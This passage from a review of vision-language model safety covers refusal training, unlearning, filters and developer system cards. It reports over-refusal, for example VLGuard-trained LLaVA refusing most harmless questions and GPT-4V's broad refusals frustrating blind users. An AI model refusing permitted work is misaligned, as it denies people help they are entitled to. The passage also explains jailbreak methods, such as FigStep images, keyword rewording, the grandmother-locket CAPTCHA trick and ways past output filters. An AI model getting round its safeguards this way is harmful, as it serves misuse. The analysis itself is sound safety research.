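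That may also explain why text examples failed for Zong and colleagues, who trained their model to refuse but left out the term that suppresses harmful answers. The method evidently matters, since unlearning did much better than refusal training on the same FigStep images. But the two studies also used different text data and judges, and Zong and colleagues tested their text-trained model on FigStep, while Chakraborty and colleagues tested theirs on *Jailbreak in pieces* and JailBreakV. To find out which difference is responsible, one could train two copies of LLaVA on the same text, one with the suppression term and one without, and test both on all three attacks.

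Other evidence suggests that refusals learned from text depend on the form of the input. In *ETA* (2024), mapping an image's vectors onto those of text tokens made unsafe responses less common. The mapping may also discard some of the image's content, so part of the drop could be due to the model understanding the image less well.

It is uncertain how much text-only unlearning worsens a model's answers to harmless questions. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about images was about the same after unlearning (68.5%) as before (68.2%). But its answers to ordinary text questions received lower scores from a model trained to predict human preferences (0.31 against 0.49). Neither test includes harmless questions that sound harmful, which are most likely to reveal over-refusal.

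### Larger training sets

Later projects used more data and tried to limit over-refusal from the start. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced BeaverTails-V, which has about 32,000 prompts with images in 20 categories of harm. Each prompt has two responses, rated separately for helpfulness and safety so that a bare refusal can't earn a high overall score just for being safe. A refusal that explains the risk and offers guidance also rates higher for safety than a plain one.

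They trained one model to predict the helpfulness ratings and another to predict harm, then used reinforcement learning to solve

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ)]

where θ stands for the parameters of the model in training, J_R is the average helpfulness of its answers and J_C is their average harm relative to an allowed limit. The weight λ rises while the answers are too harmful, which makes harm more costly, and falls once they are within the limit. Training was unstable until the team capped λ.

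Each result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. A rate of 0.5 means no change. The last four columns show results on test sets from other projects.

| Safety win rate | BeaverTails-V | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | VLGuard | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
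| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

If the coverage hypothesis is right, the gains should be largest on BeaverTails-V, which most resembles the training data, but both LLaVA models gained more on most of the outside tests. That is encouraging for developers, who can't anticipate every attack. However, win rates are weak evidence about coverage, because an answer can win by being slightly less harmful than a very harmful one, and some test sets may leave more room for improvement than others.

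Safety still traded off against helpfulness. When Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the safety ratings alone, its safety win rate on BeaverTails-V was 0.96. The combined method lost much of that gain but raised the helpfulness win rate to 0.77. These helpfulness comparisons do not measure over-refusal, because many of the prompts are harmful.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HoliSafe*, focused instead on covering varied combinations of image and text. Their data include five cases: both harmful, only the image harmful, only the text harmful, each harmless alone but harmful together, and harmless both alone and together. The training set has 4,983 images and 10,951 instruction-response pairs, and the test set has 1,799 images and 4,163 pairs. They used the training set to make SafeLLaVA, a version of LLaVA with an extra token that carries information about harm in the image to the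 backbone.

On the HoliSafe test, open models had attack success rates of 52% to 78% and refused 0.5% to 2.5% of harmless inputs. SafeLLaVA's attack success rates were below 7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and below 15% with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The larger version had the lowest attack success rate, 1.1%, but refused 6.1% of harmless inputs.

The comparison among untrained cases is more relevant to coverage. Every model was more likely to comply when only the image was harmful than when the text was harmful, whether or not the image was harmful too. This agrees with the evidence from model internals that pictures trigger refusals less reliably than words. SafeLLaVA's scores are weaker evidence, because its training and test data come from the same collection. *HoliSafe* also reports that SafeLLaVA did better on outside benchmarks than models trained on VLGuard or SPA-VL.

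### Learning the wrong cue

A model can learn to refuse the examples in a safety dataset without learning what makes them harmful. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse lasagna requests, and nearly all the lasagna examples begin with "please" while the other recipe requests don't. The model may learn to refuse any request that begins with "please".

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found that one opening word began more than 80% of the harmless questions in VLGuard, and another appeared only in harmful requests. They reworded test requests to start with one word or the other, keeping the meaning and the image the same.

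| Training given to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests answered: original → reworded | Harmless requests refused: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% → 74.4% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| Refusals, VLGuard | 0.2% → 24.7% | 4.5% → 91.8% |
| Unlearning by NPO, VLGuard | 2.5% → 7.0% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| Unlearning by RMU, VLGuard | 1.3% → 5.1% | 1.3% → 7.6% |

These figures are for one rewording of each request. With three rewordings of each, the model taught to refuse answered 55.0% of the harmful requests. Paraphrases without the special opening word had little effect. Hiding that word from the model sharply raised the probability of a refusal, so the word caused the model to answer.

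This weakens the case that VLGuard closed a coverage gap. GPT-4 wrote both the training and test instructions for VLGuard, so the near-zero rates on its test set may partly reflect wording that the two sets share. The FigStep result is harder to dismiss because FigStep comes from a different team, but rewording brought back successful attacks on FigStep too. Some refusals that seemed to be triggered by the images were triggered by the typed text.

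Chen, Yao and colleagues also found that VLGuard training reduced LLaVA's helpfulness much more than the title of the VLGuard paper suggests. On harmless questions from SPA-VL, another safety dataset, it raised the model's refusal rate from 14.7% to 68.7%, even before the questions were reworded. The two unlearning methods kept the rate below 19% and allowed only slightly more harmful answers.

The unlearning method RMU trains a model to turn its internal representation of a harmful input into something close to a fixed random vector. After this training, LLaVA refused only 4.8% of the harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. NPO, another unlearning method that pushes the model away from its original behavior on harmful inputs, produced about as many refusals as irrelevant answers. Both methods prevent harm, but a low attack success rate after unlearning isn't enough to conclude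 that a model has learned to refuse requests in images.

The rewording attack exploits a link between words and refusals. NPO and RMU don't train on refusals, so the attack didn't target a weakness of the unlearned models either. The team also tried adding optimised text to the requests, but had optimised it on the original LLaVA. An attacker who worked directly on an unlearned model might do better.

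HoliSafe has a related problem with its harmful combinations. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,400 of its cases in which the image and the question are each harmless on their own. The models scored whether the combination was harmful. Given only the question, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.914, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one 91.4% of the time. Half of the models did better with the question alone than with both the question and the image.

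On one part of another benchmark, MSSBench, the harmful and harmless cases use identical instructions, so only the image distinguishes them. Every model scored near chance (0.5). Good scores on image-text combinations may therefore come from questions whose wording reveals the harm, and a model trained on such data could easily learn to ignore the image.

Better test sets can expose models that rely on a keyword, because these models keep refusing after the danger has disappeared from the picture. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) pairs 1,181 scenarios with 2,452 altered versions in which a piece of safety-relevant evidence has changed. Some newer training methods try to make the model consider the image explicitly. *SafeGRPO* (2025) has a model describe the picture, then judge the picture, the text and their combination separately before it answers. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning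 of Vision Language Models* adds written safety reasoning to training examples with several images.

### What different filters can detect

A developer can also add a filter without changing the model. Each kind of filter has blind spots that depend on which part of the exchange it examines.

A filter that reads text out of an image can catch a photographed note asking for a lasagna recipe, but it finds nothing in a picture of a lasagna, or in a photograph of a half-filled baking dish with the typed question "What goes on next?" An image classifier might recognize the lasagna, but there is no reason to flag a picture of pasta sheets and sauce. To catch the request for the next layer, a filter has to evaluate the picture and the question together. *VLSU*, a benchmark with 17 patterns of image and text safety, tests this joint judgment.

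Filters can also have coverage gaps. *SingGuard* (2026) compared several filters on images without text, using the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most harmful images and seldom flags safe ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 for pictures of weapons and 0.19 for violence. The SingGuard filter, whose training included a balanced set of images, averaged 0.91 across all the image tests.

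The paper attributes the low scores to training that relied too heavily on text. This resembles the coverage hypothesis for chat models, but a picture of a weapon isn't a request, and the older filters may not have been designed to flag one. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4, the successor to that filter, as a classifier for typed prompts and prompts that mix text and images.

An output filter avoids much of this difficulty because it examines the answer, which is text whatever form the request took. Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text filter with only 0.6 billion parameters, on answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals.

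That is a good result for such a small filter. Like text-only unlearning, it supports the idea that harmful answers may be easier to cover than all the ways of asking for them. But the test involved one attack and compared harmful answers only with refusals, so it doesn't show how often the filter would flag a useful answer to a harmless question about a picture.

An output filter can also fail if it judges the answer in light of the typed prompt. *ETA* points out that when the harm is in the image and the typed text is harmless, a text-only scoring model may score a harmful answer above a refusal, because refusing a harmless question looks unhelpful. The paper addresses this by asking the scoring model specifically about safety.

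### False alarms and attackers who adapt

Ji and colleagues measured how often filters that check both the prompt and the response wrongly flag safe prompt-response pairs. On BeaverTails-V, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 71% of the safe pairs. The team's own filter, Beaver-Guard-V, flagged 47% in a version that only distinguished safe from unsafe, and 20% in a version that also rated severity. The severity-rating version caught 87% of the harmful pairs.

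Even the best of these rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 100 of every 100,000 exchanges were harmful, a filter with the better version's error rates would catch 87 of them and flag 19,980 harmless ones. Ordinary exchanges are probably easier to judge than those in a safety benchmark, but even with a false alarm rate of 1%, the filter would flag 999 harmless exchanges, more than eleven for each harmful one it caught. When Beaver-Guard-V flags an answer, it has the model write a new one, for up to five rounds, so a false alarm need not end in a refusal. Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately, a threat that *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) examines for filters that accept images.

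Tests with fixed attacks probably make all these defenses look better than they are. The rewording attack in *Safety Mirage* is the clearest example of what can happen when an attacker studies a defense. An attacker could find the right opening word just by looking at the public training data.

Azulay and colleagues did not adapt their cipher attack to evade the output filter. An attacker could try at least two obvious changes, either requesting the answer in a form that such a small filter may be unable to read, such as Base64, or dividing the request among several scenes, as S3TA does. A filter that checks each answer separately could miss harm that appears only when the attacker combines the answers.

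## Tests and incidents in deployed systems

A commercial chatbot usually combines a model with hidden instructions from its developer and filters that check what users send and what the model writes. Tests of the finished product are the best evidence of what a user could get out of it, but they often don't show whether the model refused a request or another part of the system blocked it.

### OpenAI's preparation of GPT-4V

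A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It was the first detailed account of a developer extending its safety work from text to images.

OpenAI found that GPT-4V refused harmful text requests as reliably as its base language model did. Learning to use images had apparently not weakened its refusals, although it had weakened those of the open models that Zong and colleagues tested. OpenAI could therefore concentrate on requests that involved images, which it tested in two main ways.

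In one test, OpenAI turned a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. Software that scans typed prompts for signs of a jailbreak can't read the words in a screenshot, so OpenAI concluded it had to rely on the model's own vision.

In another test, OpenAI took harmful requests from its text tests of GPT-4 and replaced up to two words in each with pictures that had the same meaning. A harmless request in the same format would be the text "How do I make" followed by a picture of a lasagna.

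OpenAI used the same kind of substitution to make training data. GPT-4 chose the most harmful phrases in each request, OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web, and human reviewers removed poor examples. In effect, OpenAI treated images as a gap in its safety training and added examples to cover them. After this training, 97.2% of GPT-4V's responses to requests for illicit advice were refusals.

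OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how it made the requests in that evaluation. If it substituted pictures for words there too, the score may partly measure how well the model had learned that format. Determining whether pictures made refusals less likely would also require comparing the 97.2% with how often the model refused the same requests in words.

OpenAI asked outside experts, called red teamers, to look for failures in GPT-4V. They found that the model usually refused to write about a well-known hate group when the user named it, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hateful figures or groups when the user supplied a picture without a name.

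The apparent coverage gap may simply be a failure to recognize what the pictures stood for. For example, the model identified the historical meaning of one cross but missed that hate groups had since adopted it. Lesser-known names could also get past its refusals in plain text, so part of the problem was obscurity rather than the use of images.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4V to refuse some requests that rarely arise without a picture, such as identifying a stranger or guessing someone's personality from a photograph. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and 100% of requests for conclusions that the picture couldn't support. So image-specific training can produce very consistent refusals, at least on a developer's own tests.

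These refusals made GPT-4V less useful to blind people. Be My Eyes, a company that makes tools for them, tested the model with 16,000 users, who repeatedly asked it to describe the faces of people they met. OpenAI called the model's refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone.

### How a perfect score can hide a coverage gap

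OpenAI added a filter that reads the text in uploaded images and scores it for harmful content. OpenAI tested the model and its "refusal system" together on screenshots of requests that the model should refuse, and they met the company's internal target of 100%.

If a filter blocks a share f of harmful requests, and the model refuses a share m of those that get through, the share that the product stops is

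s = f + (1 − f)m

Suppose a product's filter blocks 90% of harmful requests. If the model refuses half of the rest, the product stops 95% overall, and if it refuses 90% of the rest, the product stops 99%. A 40-point difference in the models' refusal rates therefore changes the product's result by only four points. If the filter blocks every harmful request, the product scores 100% even if the model would have answered them all.

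The difference between the models matters again when a request comes in a form that the filter can't read, such as a picture of a lasagna, because each product then relies on its model alone to handle the picture safely.

GPT-4V's 100% did not extend to every image containing text, since FigStep succeeded 34% of the time in Gong and colleagues' tests.

### Outside tests in 2023 and 2024

Dong and colleagues (2023) optimised images to mislead commercial chatbots without access to the models' parameters. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the attacks succeeded up to 22% of the time on Google's Bard, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, rejected 30% of the requests with manipulated images.

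These figures measure robustness, not jailbreak rates. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) specifies that Bard's 22% was for image descriptions, so the test measured how often altering an image changed Bard's description of it.

This may be why the attacks worked on models whose parameters the researchers didn't have, while Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images almost never transferred to other models. Attacks that change what a model sees may transfer more easily than attacks that suppress its refusals, though the two studies used different methods and models.

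Dong and colleagues also tested 100 images with content such as violence or pornography, which Bard's toxicity filter should have rejected. Their attacks got past the filter 36% of the time, and Bard then described the images. This is weak evidence about whether Bard's own safety training covered such images, because the attacks defeated a filter. The team still recommended more safeguards that act before an image reaches the model, because they considered training on optimised images expensive, harmful to accuracy and unlikely to work against other kinds of attack.

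Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of actual jailbreaks in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*. They collected 1,445 harmful questions and tried three image attacks: FigStep, the optimised images of Qi and colleagues, and those of Bailey and colleagues. They optimised the images on MiniGPT-4, then tested them on the other models. They used Llama Guard to evaluate the answers.

| Attack | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Chat | CogVLM | Fuyu | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
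|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% |
| FigStep | 0.07% | 14.5% | 16.4% | 34.9% | 36.0% | 25.9% |
| Optimised image, Qi and colleagues' method | 0% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 34.1% | 15.8% |
| Optimised image, Bailey and colleagues' method | 0% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 36.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-4V answered one question under FigStep and none under the other attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 0.2% on questions like these would have only about a 5% chance of no successes in 1,445 independent tests, so the real rates for the other attacks were probably below 0.2%.

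The optimised images' zero success rate against GPT-4V is limited evidence of the model's robustness to visual attacks. Both attacks left the harmful question in the typed prompt, where GPT-4V or a text filter could detect it without considering the image. The optimised images also had little effect on most of the open models other than MiniGPT-4.

FigStep removes the harmful words from the typed prompt, so its 0.07% success rate is better evidence that GPT-4V resisted harmful requests in images. Chen, Han and colleagues say that the model was still able to refuse, but their results don't distinguish the model's own refusals from blocking by any filters that OpenAI ran on its service.

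The 0.07% figure is also far below the 34% that Gong and colleagues reported. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams measured success. Gong and colleagues counted a question as a success if any of five attempts worked, and they had people judge the answers. Their rate on CogVLM was 87.0%, about five times the rate in the later study. The same ratio would reduce 34% only to about 7%, still a hundred times 0.07%. The questions also differed, and OpenAI may have changed the model or its filters between the tests. Outside researchers can't easily tell, because a company can update a product without changing its name.

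### The CAPTCHA in the locket

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, often a row of distorted letters, that websites use to keep out automated programs. In October 2023, a user named Denis Shiryaev tried to get Bing Chat to read one. Hackaday's *Social Engineering Chatbots With Sad-Sob Stories, For Fun And Profit* (2023) reports that he first uploaded the CAPTCHA with a question about its text. Bing Chat recognized the puzzle and refused to read it.

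Shiryaev then pasted the same CAPTCHA onto a picture of hands holding a locket and told Bing that the necklace was a keepsake from his dead grandmother. According to Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter*, Bing offered condolences and read out the text.

The incident best illustrates mismatched generalization. Bing could read the letters in the new setting, but its refusal did not carry over. Its reply treated the letters as part of a precious necklace, which suggests that it no longer identified them as a CAPTCHA.

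Competing objectives may have contributed, since the story also put pressure on Bing to help someone who was grieving. Shiryaev changed both the picture and the story at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. Testing the plain CAPTCHA with the story, and the locket with a neutral question, could have separated their effects. The evidence is also from one conversation with one product, and Bing might not have given the same answer every time.

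The Decoder presumed that Bing Chat used GPT-4V to process images. OpenAI's system card lists a test of how accurately GPT-4V solved CAPTCHAs, but no test of whether it refused to solve them. A refusal test that used only plain CAPTCHAs would not have revealed the problem, because Bing already refused those.

### What OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes image tests that the company first used for an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. The tests present prohibited requests that combine text and images, and measure the share of responses that are safe. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

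Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists what appear to be older models' scores on the same tests. These scores are second-hand but give some idea of how hard the tests are.

| Safe responses | Hate | Extremism | Illicit content | Attack planning | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 96.4% | 94.6% | 95.6% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
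| o3 | 93.5% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 96.8% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

GPT-4o scored at least 94.6% in every category, yet the MML attack, which disguises text in an image, succeeded against it at least 81% of the time in two separate academic studies. A high score on a fixed set of inputs shows that a product or model resists those inputs, but not why, and it is a poor guide to how the model will treat a kind of image that the test left out.

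The measure also counts any safe response as a success, including a harmless answer to a picture that the model misread.

OpenAI's text and image scores are not comparable. Its main safety tests use difficult conversations based on real use, including cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI introduced them because models were getting nearly perfect scores on the older ones. The image tests use different requests, so a higher score on images than on text wouldn't mean that images were safer.

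OpenAI runs the main tests without the filters and other safeguards it puts around the model in its products, which avoids one problem with GPT-4V's 100% result. In its description of the image tests, OpenAI doesn't specify whether it ran them the same way.

### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives separate results for text and images, but only as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. The change was +0.10% for text, +0.11% for requests in several languages and −0.33% for images. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page, these results come from automated tests, not human evaluators or red teaming.

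These changes are tiny, and even their direction is unclear. Google describes them as changes in performance, so a minus sign should mean a worse result. But it labels the two increases "non-egregious", which makes more sense if a plus sign means more violations.

The bigger problem is that the underlying rate can't be worked out from a change alone. If −0.33% means fewer violations, the rate could have fallen from 1.33% to 1.00% or from 40.33% to 40.00%. The starting rates for text and images are both unknown, so comparing the two changes can't show whether Gemini refuses text or image requests more reliably. Azulay and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly half of the requests in two of their image attacks, although they may have counted partial answers.

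Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, including a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi complained that the report often gave scores without enough explanation to tell what they meant. Thezvi also accused Google of comparing Argon with different older models on different measures so that Argon always came out ahead. Relative scores are particularly vulnerable to this because they depend on which model the developer chooses for comparison.

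A powerful model may also go without a model card for some time. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed Argon but not the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The New Indian Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon with focus on coding, cybersecurity* reports that Google was at first offering Carbon only to selected cybersecurity professionals.

The most useful evidence about Anthropic's Claude models concerns the layers around the model and isn't specific to images. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at responding to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) on its own site, claude.ai. Another company using the same model with different instructions would not automatically get that improvement.

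Anthropic found in an automated audit that the later Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, explains that Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. Researchers could therefore send the same harmful requests to both, as text and as images. Mythos's responses would show how well the model's own refusals extend to images, and comparing them with Fable's would show how much the classifiers add.

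### Independent tests of recent models

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026), an outside evaluation, tested models from several companies on ordinary safety benchmarks and on adversarial inputs designed to make a model fail. The models did well on the ordinary benchmarks, but all of them were substantially less safe under adversarial testing, both with text alone and with text and images together.

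The contrast is a good reason not to rely on developers' fixed image tests. But it doesn't show a gap specific to images, because the models were also vulnerable through text. To show one, the testers would need matched text and image requests, like those in the better academic comparisons.

OpenAI already uses a method that could help with unfamiliar attacks. In its fixed jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In another test, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

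OpenAI doesn't mention images in its descriptions of these jailbreak tests. In an image version, the attacker could try the same requests through text and through images, with the filters off. Repeating the test with the filters on would show how much of the product's resistance came from the model rather than the filters.
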